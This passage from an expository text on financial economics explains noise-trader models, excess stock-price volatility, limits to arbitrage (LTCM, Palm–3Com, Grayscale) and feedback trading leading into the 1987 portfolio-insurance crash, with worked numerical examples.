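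The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that investors are short-lived. Somebody who could hold the asset for decades would buy at 0.86 and wait. De Long and colleagues compared their short-lived investors to professional managers whose clients check the results often. The second is that noise traders are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average. If they are too optimistic by only 0.01 on average, the third term adds 0.10 to the price, and the asset trades slightly above its value. The price keeps moving whatever their average mood, even though the asset's income is perfectly certain, so the model is a better guide to volatility than to whether prices are too high or too low.

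### Do noise traders go broke?

The most surprising result of the model is that noise traders can earn more than informed ones. The average difference in their yearly returns is

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²).

Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset, so they collect more of the extra return it pays. Their changeable moods also make it risky to bet against them, which discourages other traders from doing so. But their optimism raises the price they pay, and their timing is poor because they buy most when other noise traders are buying too.

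With the numbers used above, noise traders' losses from bad timing far outweigh any gain from their optimism. Whatever their average mood, they earn at least 1.1 less a year than informed traders, which is more than a whole unit of the asset is worth. Noise traders can come out ahead at some level of optimism only if γμσ exceeds (1 + r)², and in the example γμσ is 0.05 while (1 + r)² is 1.10. Raising γ to 30 and the average optimism to 0.2 puts them slightly ahead, but the asset then trades at about 0.28 on average. So in the version without dividend risk, Friedman's conclusion survives except under rather extreme conditions.

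It is much weaker once dividends are uncertain, as they are for real shares. Suppose the yearly dividend varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, only 2% of investors are noise traders, and they are too optimistic by 0.02 on average, with γ back at 1. Each noise trader then holds about twice as much of the asset as an informed trader. The extra unit earns about 0.02 a year more than the safe asset, bad timing costs 0.01, and the noise traders end up about 0.01 ahead. Shares pay a reward for risk, and investors who are too optimistic collect more of it because they hold more shares. De Long and colleagues found this case less interesting than the one in which noise traders profit from risk they create, but it is more plausible.

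A higher average return does not guarantee survival, as De Long and colleagues themselves warned. For example, a bet that is equally likely to raise a gambler's wealth by 50% or cut it by 40% gains 5% per round on average. After 20 rounds, average wealth is 2.65 times the original stake, but a typical gambler, with ten wins and ten losses, has about a third of the stake left. A few very large winners pull up the average. Friedman could therefore still argue that most noise traders go broke, even if they earn more on average.

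De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) showed in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that noise traders who misjudge how much prices vary can end up with most of the wealth, with a probability close to one. Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20%, and a cautious investor puts half of her money into them. An equally cautious investor who believes the variance is half its true size puts in all of his. Her wealth typically grows 2.5 points a year faster than the safe rate and his grows 4 points faster, so after 50 years he has about twice as much. She has made no mistake, because she preferred steadier returns. But in the 1991 model noise traders don't affect prices, so it doesn't show that they could dominate a market while also distorting it.

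Whether noise traders survive also depends on how new investors choose a strategy. In an extension of the 1990 model, each generation copies whichever type of trader did better in the previous one. Noise traders never die out if investors compare raw returns and dividends are uncertain, but they dwindle almost to nothing if investors adjust for risk. Fund advertisements usually lead with past returns, which suggests that comparing raw returns is at least common.

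The model also requires noise traders to make similar errors. If their errors about different shares were unrelated, informed traders could spread their bets over hundreds of companies and remove nearly all the mispricing. In the Iowa election market, careful traders could sell to overoptimistic supporters of both candidates. In a boom, by contrast, most enthusiasts are biased in the same direction. Campbell, Lettau and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Equity Risk Two Decades Later*, note that periods of high volatility in individual shares often begin with high prices and intense trading by small investors, and that there is often evidence of extreme optimism at such times. This is consistent with shared errors, but it doesn't prove that they moved prices.

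### Cheap trading for everyone

In the late 1990s, automation was also changing trading for small investors, though Premise 3 treats it as an advantage for informed traders. Americans had about 1.5 million online brokerage accounts in 1996, and Varian reported in September 1998 that the number should reach 5.3 million by the end of the year. Online accounts already handled about a quarter of trades by individuals. Competition among 74 online brokers had cut the commission from $53 a trade to $16 in two years.

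The online broker E-Trade said that its customers averaged 25 trades a year, against four to six for customers of ordinary discount brokers and one or two for those of full-service firms. An investor who went from five trades a year at $53 each to 25 at $16 each would pay $400 a year instead of $265. The 25-trade average is E-Trade's own figure, and it can't show how many customers traded more because trades were cheaper, since the broker probably attracted people who wanted to trade a lot anyway.

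A high commission stops people from acting on a weak hunch. Somebody who thinks that $1,000 of shares will rise by 3% expects to make $30. At a commission of $53 per trade, buying and selling would cost $106, and even at $16 it would cost $32. After the large US brokers cut their commissions on share trades to zero in late 2019, the same person could expect a profit, whether or not the hunch was any good.

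The best-known case of small investors moving a share price together is GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops. Its shares closed at about $17 on 4 January 2021 and at about $348 on 27 January, as users of the internet forum WallStreetBets encouraged each other to buy. By 4 February they had fallen back below $60. No plausible news about the business could justify a twentyfold rise and a collapse within five weeks. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet on a fall, lost more than half of its value in January. Like the informed trader in the model, it thought the price was wrong, and other traders then pushed the price further in the wrong direction. Some of the buying came from funds closing such bets, but SEC staff concluded that enthusiasm for the stock did more to sustain the rise.

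Phone apps and free trading made it easier for people to buy GameStop, and the internet made it easier for them to find each other. This doesn't show that trading algorithms caused the episode, because people decided to buy the stock.

Since 2022 investors have also been able to buy options on the S&P 500 index that expire on any trading day. Someone who buys one on the day it expires can lose the whole stake by the afternoon, so Friedman's mechanism ought to work faster here than anywhere else. Losses can empty a gambler's account within a week, but they don't prevent new gamblers from opening accounts, a possibility that De Long and colleagues called the P. T. Barnum rule, after the showman's supposed remark that a sucker is born every minute.

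AI assistants that suggest trades could either reduce or increase the volatility that noise traders cause. An assistant that talks a customer out of buying on a rumour prevents a noise trade. One that gives a million customers the same bad tip produces a shared error, which noise traders need to move prices.

### Prices that move more than dividends

If noise traders matter, prices should move more than news about value can explain. Robert Shiller published the best-known test of this in 1981. In an efficient market with a constant required return, today's price is the best forecast of P*, the sum of the discounted dividends that shareholders will later receive. The errors of the best forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast, since otherwise the forecaster could use the correlation to improve it. The variance of P* therefore equals the variance of the price plus the variance of the errors,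 so the price should vary less than P*.

In the US data, the market price varies far more than P*. Shiller calculated P* for every year since 1871 from the dividends that companies in the S&P index actually paid, discounted at the market's average return of 7.6% a year after inflation. P* forms a nearly smooth, steadily rising line, and the real index swings widely around it. Prices in 1932 were extremely low, but later dividends were not low enough, for long enough, to justify them. Shiller compared the market to a weather forecaster whose forecasts jump about while the temperature hardly changes.

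Robert Merton, who was optimistic about the innovation spiral, was among the critics of Shiller's argument, in a 1986 paper with Terry Marsh. One common objection was that the smooth line is visible only in hindsight. Investors in 1932 could not know that dividends would return to their old path, and may reasonably have feared a disaster that never came. Such uncertainty can be large. In Shiller's own update, P* for 2013 is 1,292 if dividends then grow at 5.1% a year, as in the preceding decade, but 669 if they grow at 2.5%, the average for the preceding 30 years. The index itself ranged from 1,494 to 1,802 that year. Shiller accepted that fears of disaster need not be irrational, but asked why they should come and go often enough to produce the swings in prices.

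The other main objection is that investors don't always require the same return. When the required return on the invented stock rises from 5% to 5.5%, its value drops from 100 to 2 / (0.055 − 0.03) = 80, even if dividends don't change. If investors want more compensation for risk in bad times, prices should swing more than dividends. Shiller recalculated P* with actual interest rates, and again with a required return based on people's consumption. Neither version followed actual prices closely. He also cites John Campbell and John Ammer, who found in 1993 that unexpected returns on US shares since the Second World War had varied two to three times as much as news about dividend growth. That is good evidence that dividends are not the main source of the swings, but it doesn't distinguish a sensible change in the required return from a change of mood, because nobody observes either directly.

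Shiller has a formula in which moods and informed traders share the market. Take a share that will pay 5 a year for ever, with a required return of 5%, so that it is worth 100. Ordinary investors are in a mood that would take the price to 140 if they were alone. If the informed traders' reluctance to take risk is φ, the price is

(5 + φ × 140) / (0.05 + φ).

The price is 100 when φ is zero and 120 when φ is 0.05, and it approaches 140 as φ grows very large. If moods change slowly and informed traders react at once to each new sign of their direction, daily returns are almost impossible to predict even though the price level is wrong. Shiller doesn't think this applies equally to every price. He quotes Paul Samuelson's view that the market prices individual companies well relative to each other but gets the overall level wrong.

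David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers reported in *What Moves Stock Prices?* that news about the economy could hardly explain more than a third of the variation in the market's returns, and that many of the largest moves came on days without major news. In *Information, Trading, and Volatility*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019) used software to pick out the news that matters to individual companies. That news accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. The rest isn't necessarily noise, because when exchanges are open people also trade on their own research, which never appears in a news report.

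### Before and after automation

Campbell and colleagues measured the volatility of US shares from 1926 to 2021. They split it into the movement of the whole market, the extra movement of each industry, and the extra movement of each company.

| Average annual volatility, larger companies weighted more | 1962–1997 | Since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 12% | 18% |
| Industry | 9% | 14% |
| Individual company | 26% | 28% |

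The variance of whole-market returns has more than doubled, so forecasts that computers would calm the market have been wrong so far. Small price jumps between the bid and the ask can't explain the increase, since over the last two decades the variance is almost the same whether it is measured with daily or weekly returns.

Average volatility was higher after 1997 than from 1962 to 1997, but that doesn't show that computers caused the increase. The earlier period was calm by historical standards, and volatility during the Great Depression, when people traded on floors and by telephone, was higher than at any time since. In *Business Cycles, Financial Crises, and Stock Volatility*, Schwert found that volatility rose in recessions and financial crises from 1834 to 1987, a period almost entirely before automated trading. Much of the increase after 1997 came from spikes around the technology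 boom and bust, the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and the pandemic, with quiet stretches in between. Electronic trading spread fastest on the New York Stock Exchange between 2005 and 2009, which included part of a quiet stretch and the worst of the crisis.

The volatility of individual companies' shares is no better as evidence against automated trading. *Has Idiosyncratic Volatility Increased?*, by Chiah, Gharghori and Zhong, shows that it fell between 1998 and 2017. Campbell and colleagues, whose data run to 2021, find that it fell after the technology boom and then rose in later crises. They attribute the changes to the age and size of listed companies and to investors' moods, which they consider especially important for the short-lived spikes.

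Some people at the time blamed technology. Brock (1999), in *Explaining Global Market Turmoil*, told a conference at Australia's central bank that computers had made markets more volatile. He argued that news used to reach investors at different times, and high costs kept many of them from acting on it. Now everybody heard at once, held much the same expectations because they followed the same famous analysts, and could sell immediately at almost no cost. He claimed that a disappointing profit figure moved a share three or four times as much as it would have three decades earlier. His argument is close to the one the software-agent researchers made about friction. It is plausible, but he argued from theory and did not measure the effect. The whole market has only one history, so its volatility offers no clean comparison like the one from the NYSE's staggered switch in 2003.

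Volatility can rise while noise falls. Suppose the daily variance of a share is 4, half from information and half from noise. If better research raises the information part to 5 and cheaper trading cuts the noise part to 1, the variance rises to 6, but noise falls from half of it to a sixth. Better information can also make prices steadier. If investors learn today that a dividend due in ten years will be lower by 1, the price falls by 1/1.05¹⁰, or 0.61, at a 5% discount rate. If they find out only on the day it is due, the price falls by the full 1. So volatility and the accuracy of prices can rise together or move in opposite directions.

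Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in a paper with the same title as the older one, *What moves stock prices?*, tried to separate information from noise in US share prices from 1960 to 2015. They traced how a share's price responds to a surprise, such as a burst of buying, and counted the part of the move that lasts as information and the part that reverses as noise. Noise made up 31% of the variance of daily returns over the whole period. Its share grew from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, partly because dealers were colluding to keep spreads wide, and then fell sharply, most of all for small companies. The share of company-specific information kept growing throughout the spread of algorithmic trading.

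This is the best evidence for the optimists in the volatility record. The fall in noise coincided with better liquidity and smaller price steps, and when Brogaard and colleagues looked at the cuts in price steps separately, the results agreed with earlier studies of their effects. They did not test algorithmic trading in the same way, so its contribution is uncertain. The noise they measured is also fairly short-lived. They calculated it separately for each share in each year, so they could detect a price that overshoots and comes back within weeks. If enthusiasm lifted the invented stock from 100 to 140 and kept it there for three years, most of that rise would count as information.

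## Limits to arbitrage: why seeing a wrong price is not enough

Suppose a fund knows that the invented stock is worth 100 while enthusiasts are paying 140 for it. The fund can sell borrowed shares at 140 and buy them back once the price has fallen. Premise 4 assumes that informed traders keep doing this until the price is right. De Long and colleagues gave one reason to doubt this: the enthusiasts may become even more optimistic before they correct their mistake. Most of the other reasons also have little to do with how well the fund understands the stock.

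### What a riskless trade costs

In textbook arbitrage, such as buying a share on one exchange while selling it for more on another, the trader needs no money and takes no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that this description fails even in a nearly ideal case.

Suppose that identical futures contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is certain to have made 5,000 marks when the contracts expire, but must first deposit a total of 6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000 while the London price stays the same, the Frankfurt exchange immediately collects another 5,000 from the trader to pay the other side of the trade. The final profit is still 5,000, but the trader now needs a total of 11,500 in cash to hold the position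 until the contracts expire. A trader who can't find the cash must close the position at a loss of 5,000.

Most real arbitrage is harder than this. Nobody can calculate the value of a share as exactly as that of a bond, and a share has no expiry date on which its price must equal its value. The few specialists who know enough to make such bets mostly use money from investors, who can ask for it back.

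### A fund that is right and runs short of money

Shleifer and Vishny put these facts into a model with three periods. One unit of an asset is on sale, and everyone will learn in period 3 that it is worth 1. Until then, pessimistic noise traders are willing to spend only 1 − S on it in total, where S is the size of their pessimism. A group of funds that know the true value spend F. Because there is one unit, the price is simply all the money spent on it:

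p = 1 − S + F.

In period 1 the pessimism is 0.3 and the funds invest all of their 0.2, so the price is 0.90. In period 2 the pessimism deepens to 0.4. The funds have now lost money on paper, and the price depends on how their clients react. Let w be the amount by which the funds shrink for each 1 they lose. Then

F₂ = 0.2 − w × 0.2 × (1 − p₂/0.9) and p₂ = 0.6 + F₂.

| What the clients do | w | Funds' money in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Units the funds hold (0.222 before) |
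|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make good the loss | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.250 |
| Leave in what remains | 1 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw as much again as the funds lost | 2 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.167 |

In the last row, the funds sell a quarter of their holding at 0.72, although anyone who buys at that price is certain to make 39% by the next period. If clients withdrew 2 for every 1 the funds lost, the funds would have nothing left, and the price would be 0.60, the same as with no informed traders.

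The clients may be acting sensibly, since they see a loss and can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. Shleifer and Vishny note that if clients knew the manager's ability, they would respond to such a loss by investing more, because the asset has become a better bargain. Explaining the trade may not help much, since managers keep their methods secret to prevent copying and clients would struggle to judge the explanation.

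The funds in the model already know the asset's value exactly, so better analysis of the asset can't improve the outcome. A cleverer fund might, however, foresee the second wave of pessimism. If all the funds foresaw it, they would invest only half their money at first, and the price would be 0.80 in both periods, instead of 0.90 in the first and 0.72 in the second. The first price would be further from the true value and the second closer to it. Funds may also hold back some cash when they only think a second wave is possible. In Shleifer and Vishny's own example, where w is 1.2, they do so if they put its probability above 35%.

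Capital makes a much bigger difference. If the funds had 0.4 that nobody could withdraw, the price would be 1 throughout. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about amounts of money. The optimists' best answer is that a trading program could reinvest its profits until it no longer needed clients. That would take time, as it does for Shiller's skilled investors, and the program would have to avoid ruin in the meantime.

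Shleifer and Vishny doubted that other investors would step in when the funds had to sell. They argued that arbitrage is specialised, so outsiders seldom know enough to take over, and that after a very large shock most insiders have already invested all they have. Their example is the fall in American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialised in cheap shares bought early, lost most of their clients' money and had to sell into the decline. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds weren't around to benefit.

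Later evidence supports the mechanism. In *Hedge Fund Stock Trading in the Financial Crisis of 2007–2009* (2012), Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and Rabih Moussawi found that hedge funds sold about 29% of their shares in the second half of 2008, mainly to meet withdrawals and demands from lenders. After poor returns, hedge-fund clients withdrew money about three times as intensely as mutual-fund clients did. This doesn't prove that withdrawals make mispricing worse on average. As Shleifer and Vishny acknowledged, clients who chase performance also give funds more money when a price begins to recover, which can speed up the correction.

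### When lenders ask for more

Clients may take weeks to withdraw their money, but lenders can act the same day. Suppose the invented stock, worth 100, trades at 90. A fund with 1,000 of its own buys 100 shares, paying 10 a share and borrowing the other 80. The 10 is its *margin*, the part of the price that the lender won't finance. If the stock falls to 85, the shares are worth 8,500 and the debt is still 8,000, so the fund has 500 left. At a margin of 10 a share, 500 is enough for only 50 shares, so the fund has to sell the other 50.

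The lender may also decide that a stock that moves this much needs a margin of 20. The fund can then keep only 25 shares and has to sell 75. The sales push the price down, which costs the fund more of its own money and makes the lender more nervous. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* calls the two parts of this process a loss spiral and a margin spiral. A market can stay liquid while its dealers have just enough capital, then suddenly become illiquid after a tiny further loss. The paper shows that margins escalated within a few days of the crash of October 1987.

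The problem is again a lack of trust. A lender who was sure that the stock was worth 100 would have no reason to raise the margin when the price fell to 85, but the lender sees only a falling price, which could equally be the start of a collapse.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is the best-known example, and an awkward one for the perfection forecast, because Robert Merton was a partner, as was his fellow Nobel laureate Myron Scholes. In one typical trade, the fund bought an older US government bond and sold a newly issued one that made almost the same payments but cost slightly more because traders preferred the newest bond. Such price gaps are tiny, so the fund had to borrow heavily to earn much from them.

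LTCM began 1998 with about $4.8 billion in capital and roughly $125 billion of assets, so a loss of less than 4% on the assets would have wiped it out. In August, Russia defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded securities, and price gaps that LTCM had expected to close instead widened almost everywhere at once. The fund lost more than 90% of its capital in 1998, according to the summary of a GAO report. In September the Federal Reserve, fearing that a sudden sale of LTCM's positions would harm other markets, arranged for 14 banks and brokers to put $3.6 billion into the fund.

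The firms that took over the portfolio had recovered their money, with a modest profit, by early 2000, which suggests that many of the gaps did close, roughly as the models had predicted. But LTCM didn't fail only because it ran short of money. Its partners had underestimated how far its separate bets could lose together, and at the end of 1997 they had returned about $2.7 billion to investors because they saw too few good opportunities. A better model would have shown that they should borrow less. LTCM would then probably have survived, but it would also have done less to close the gaps. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), named excessive leverage as the main policy problem, but any limit on borrowing also limits how much an informed trader can do to correct a wrong price.

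### Waiting for the others

Funds with plenty of money may still prefer not to correct a price. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models informed traders who together have enough money to end a bubble at any time but let it grow, because each earns more by staying in and selling just before the crash.

Suppose the invented stock trades at 140 and its price is growing by 20% a year, while a safe investment pays 5%. Staying in for another month earns about 1.25% more than the safe investment. A crash back to 100 costs 28.6%. A trader who knows all this should therefore stay in unless the chance of a crash in the coming month is above 1.25/28.6, or about 4.4%. In general, the trader sells when

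chance of a crash per year > (growth of the price − safe return) / (overpricing as a share of the price).

The bubble bursts once a certain proportion of informed traders have sold, but they notice the overpricing at different times, and none of them knows whether they noticed early. If the critical proportion takes 30 months to notice, the chance of a crash in any one month is only about 3%, so nobody sells soon enough to stop the bubble from reaching 140, and it ends for some outside reason. If it takes a year, the traders burst the bubble themselves, but only after the overpricing has reached about 15% of the price.

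That 15% is the extra growth of 15% a year multiplied by one year, assuming the bubble is equally likely to have started at any date. If noticing took two months, the overpricing would reach only 2.5%. This supports the optimists, because machines that detect overpricing sooner should make such bubbles smaller. But Abreu and Brunnermeier also use the delay to stand for differences of opinion, and machines that process the accounts in a second may still differ for years in their forecasts of the next few decades of dividends. In *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), the same uncertainty about when others will act delays the correction of mispricing more generally, because traders pay to hold their positions while they wait.

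The technology bubble fits the theory fairly well. The Nasdaq Composite index rose by 86% in 1999, passed 5,000 in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its peak value by October 2002. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued and held them anyway. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger Fund's experience is closer to Shleifer and Vishny's account. It refused to buy technology shares and closed after its returns fell far behind those of the technology shares.

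The two funds might be unrepresentative, but Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel reached a similar conclusion from the holdings of many hedge funds in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). The funds had invested heavily in technology shares and sold many of them shortly before prices fell. The best-informed traders in the market had made money but had done little to correct prices.

### When the mistake was plain arithmetic

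In a bubble, people can reasonably disagree about value, and nobody knows when the price will fall. Palm and 3Com are a harder case for premise 4 because they involved neither problem. Palm made hand-held computers and belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

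Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so the Palm shares inside each 3Com share were worth 1.525 × 95.06, or about $145. 3Com also had more than $10 a share in cash and securities, and a business of its own. Yet 3Com shares closed at $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculated in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that these prices implied a value of minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion, for everything in 3Com except Palm. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, but it took 47 trading days to disappear.

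The obvious trade was to buy one 3Com share and sell 1.525 borrowed Palm shares, but lenders were hard to find. The public held only about 23 million Palm shares, many in small investors' accounts that brokers weren't set up to lend from. Share lending also has no central market, so lenders and borrowers had to find each other one by one.

The borrowed Palm shares that traders had sold came to 19% of the company's publicly held shares at the first count, 45% a month later and 148% in July. (The figure can pass 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again.) As this supply grew, Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's. The error had been widely known for months, but the price corrected only about as fast as people could find shares to borrow.

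Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the prices were not wrong. Owners of publicly traded Palm shares could lend them for fees of about 25% a year in April and about 50% after 9 May. 3Com could not lend its own Palm shares because it had not registered them for public sale. In the paper's example, a traded share costs 100, of which 28 is the value of future lending fees, so a Palm share held by 3Com is worth only 72. They add that the distribution might not have happened. In an earlier study of 84 comparable cases, the prices never converged in 30% of them.

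Lending fees can explain a good deal of Palm's price, but even if the rest of 3Com had been worth nothing, they would have had to account for about $41 of the $95 on the first day. The highest fee Cherkes and colleagues report, 60% a year, would bring in roughly that much over the nine months to December.

Lamont and Thaler's stronger objection is that somebody always owns each share without lending it. At the peak, investors held about $2.5 billion of Palm shares that earned them no lending fee. Cherkes and colleagues accept that this puzzle remains and suggest that those investors doubted the distribution would happen. But on 17 March a Palm share cost $55.25, while a combination of options that would pay the same as a share in November, whether or not the distribution happened, cost $42.62. So at least some buyers of Palm were probably paying too much without knowing it.

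Premise 4 fails on either account. If Cherkes and colleagues are right, nobody passed up a free profit, but Palm's price was still far above what its future income was worth, and the people who knew this couldn't sell enough shares to bring it down. Palm wasn't the only such case. Lamont and Thaler found 18 American companies that had sold part of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and promised to distribute the rest. Six of these parents were at some point worth less than their stakes in the subsidiaries.

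### The reply that institutions adapt

Merton and Bodie, who expected new institutions to offset such failures, objected that their critics' models leave institutions out. In their example, people underestimate how long they will live and would pay $40 a year for life insurance that costs $20 to provide. Early insurers make large profits, others see the mortality data and enter the market, and competition cuts the price to $20, even though every customer still underestimates how long they will live.

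Merton and Bodie gave similar explanations for several other products and practices. An investor who hates regretting a sale can buy a "look-back" option, which gives the right to sell at the highest price reached during its term. A fund company can put overconfident analysts on a committee that moderates their forecasts. Investors who irrationally refuse to buy foreign shares still get foreign exposure if the domestic companies they own invest abroad. Governments insure bank deposits because a rumour could otherwise start a run that ruins a sound bank.

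The insurance argument works because an insurer can write as many policies as it likes and knows roughly what each will cost. But in March 2000, traders could add to the supply of Palm shares only by borrowing existing ones and selling them. Merton and Bodie's reply should therefore be strongest where a firm can convert the cheaper asset into the more expensive one. Exchange-traded funds are a good test of this.

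Shares in such a fund trade on an exchange, and large trading firms can swap a basket of the fund's assets for new shares, or swap shares back for the assets. If the basket costs 100 and the share trades at 101, a firm buys the basket, swaps it for a share and sells the share, usually within a day, without having to wait for other investors to change their minds about the price.

Investors in the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust could not exchange its shares for the bitcoin it held, and in December 2022 the shares traded almost 50% below the value of the coins. In January 2024, after a court fight with the SEC, the trust became an exchange-traded fund, and the gap nearly vanished. Once the regulator allowed the change, the fund worked as Merton and Bodie would have expected.

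Holders of shares in MicroStrategy, a software company that had put most of its money into bitcoin, had no such right of exchange. In November 2024 the company's market value was about three times the value of its bitcoin, although by then anyone could hold bitcoin cheaply through a fund. Its supporters argued that it could sell expensive shares to increase the bitcoin it held per share, which might justify some premium. A year later most of the premium had gone. Exchange-traded funds also do not correct the prices of the assets they hold. If every share a fund holds costs 140 but is worth 100, the fund will trade at 140.

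Funds can prevent the client withdrawals in Shleifer and Vishny's model by locking in capital. In 1997 Shleifer and Vishny thought that contracts that did this were uncommon, because clients feared being stuck with a bad manager. Many hedge funds now use them. George Aragon found in *Share Restrictions and Asset Pricing* (2007) that funds with such terms earned about 4 to 7 percentage points a year more than funds without them. This suggests that patient money helps but remained scarce, since competition would have removed most of the advantage if such money had been plentiful. Locked-in capital also doesn't protect a fund from its lenders. LTCM was forced to sell even though its clients had agreed to leave their money in for years, and quantitative funds that had borrowed heavily were forced to sell in August 2007.

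Institutions can also change in ways that weaken arbitrage. A bank that needs dollars for three months can borrow them directly, or it can borrow yen and use currency contracts to turn them into dollars now and back into yen later at a price fixed today. The two methods should cost the same, and before 2007 they nearly did. In *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018), Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan found that the two costs had differed by about a quarter of a percentage point a year for major currencies since 2010. Any bank's computers can detect the gap. It seems to persist mainly because rules introduced after the financial crisis, for good reason, make banks hold more capital against every trade, including the safe ones, which raises the cost of closing the gap.

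### Have markets become less efficient?

Clifford Asness, who co-founded the investment firm AQR, argues in *The Less-Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2024) that during his career of more than thirty years, markets have become worse at pricing shares relative to each other over periods of months and years. His main evidence is the gap in valuation between expensive and cheap shares, which was extraordinarily wide in 1999 and 2000 and even wider around 2020. He considers low interest rates and index funds as possible causes but gives most weight to technology, including social media and constant, game-like trading on phones.

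Asness has a stake in the question, since his firm bets on cheap shares and lost money on those bets while the valuation gap between cheap and expensive shares widened. A wide gap may also be justified if the expensive companies really will grow faster, as several of the largest did. Lamont and Thaler chose cases like Palm because this argument is nearly impossible to settle for ordinary shares, where showing that a price is wrong requires an agreed model of the right one. Asness's view is compatible with the finding of Brogaard and colleagues that short-lived noise has fallen since the 1990s. Fast traders can correct an overshoot within days at little risk, but a bet against enthusiasm that lasts three years still needs patient clients and lenders.

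Under premise 4, when somebody else's buying raises a price, investors should sell until the rise has almost disappeared. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), estimated that when investors move $1 from bonds into US shares, the total value of the share market rises by about $5. The exact figure is disputed, but even a much smaller one would mean that few investors sell when the market as a whole becomes expensive.

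Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche studied individual shares in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (2025). When some investors stop reacting to prices, as people do when they switch to index funds, the remaining investors trade more aggressively, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests, but they make up for only about two thirds of the change. Haddad and colleagues estimate that two decades of growth in index investing have made total demand for shares about 11% less responsive to price.

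## Machines that act alike: feedback, crowding and crashes

The obstacles that stop an informed fund from correcting a price would matter less if wrong prices were rare, as premise 5 suggests they should be. If each trading program makes its own mistakes, programs that value a stock too highly will trade with those that value it too low, and the price will stay near the right level. The premise fails if many programs make the same mistake at once or react in the same way to a price that has already moved.

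### How shared errors add up

Suppose the company behind the invented stock publishes an ambiguous report, and 100 programs read it. Each has an even chance of mistaking it for good news and buying 100 shares or mistaking it for bad news and selling 100. If the mistakes are independent, most of the orders cancel out, and the net order is typically about 100 × √100 = 1,000 shares. The order book holds bids for 1,500, so it can usually absorb a sale of that size. If all the programs use the same method, they all buy or all sell, and the net order is 10,000 shares.

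If ten of the programs share a method and the other ninety err independently, the ten move the price about as much as the ninety. The ten together trade 1,000 shares in one direction, and the ninety typically produce a net order of about 950.

Programs can also act alike without misreading anything, because they all see the same price. *Feedback trading* means buying because the price has risen, or selling because it has fallen. Suppose the price drops by 1 for some outside reason. Feedback traders sell 1,000 shares for every 1 that the price falls, and every 1,000 shares they sell push it down by another 0.50. The first drop causes a second of 0.50, which causes a third of 0.25, and so on until the price has fallen by 2. In general,

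total fall = first fall / (1 − f),

where f is the further fall that a fall of 1 sets off. If feedback traders sell 1,800 shares instead of 1,000, f is 0.9 and the total fall is 10. At 2,000 shares f reaches 1, and the price keeps dropping until something else stops it. Bargain hunters lower f. If they buy 800 shares for every 1 that the price falls, they offset 800 of the 1,800 sold, and the price again falls by only 2.

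### Flash crashes, forced sales and the ends of bubbles

In a flash crash, sell orders arrive faster than buyers can respond. Automation can cause one because programs can empty an order book before a person understands what is happening.

In a forced sale by crowded funds, several funds with similar holdings have to raise cash or reduce risk, and each fund's sales cause losses for the others. The selling can last for days or weeks. The British government review *Leverage, forced asset sales and market stability* lists margin accounts and bank capital rules among the sources of forced selling, and neither depends on computers. But shared models can make funds' holdings more alike, and programs can speed up the sales.

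When a bubble ends, people stop believing in the high valuation, and the price may not recover for years, as with technology shares after 2000. Automation may change how fast the fall begins, but it does little to change the cause, which is that the price was too high.

### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a rule for limiting losses by selling shares as prices fell. In a simple version, a pension fund worth 100 sets a floor of 80 and keeps three times the difference between its value and the floor, or 60, in shares. If share prices drop by 10%, its shares are worth 54 and the whole fund 94. The difference is now 14, so the fund must cut its shares to 42 by selling 12.

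The rule protects one fund as long as somebody else buys the shares it sells. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a former staff member of the official inquiry, puts the value of shares managed this way by October 1987 at $60 billion to $90 billion. That was only 2 or 3% of the US market, but if all the firms managing those shares had followed the example, a 10% drop in prices would have required them to sell at least $12 billion.

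The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported concerns on 12 October that the selling "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks", according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007). Two days later, poor trade figures and a proposed tax change that threatened takeovers set off a decline, and the S&P 500 lost more than 9% that week. By Friday evening the insurers had sold less than their models required. Other institutions guessed that the insurers had more to sell and sold ahead of them.

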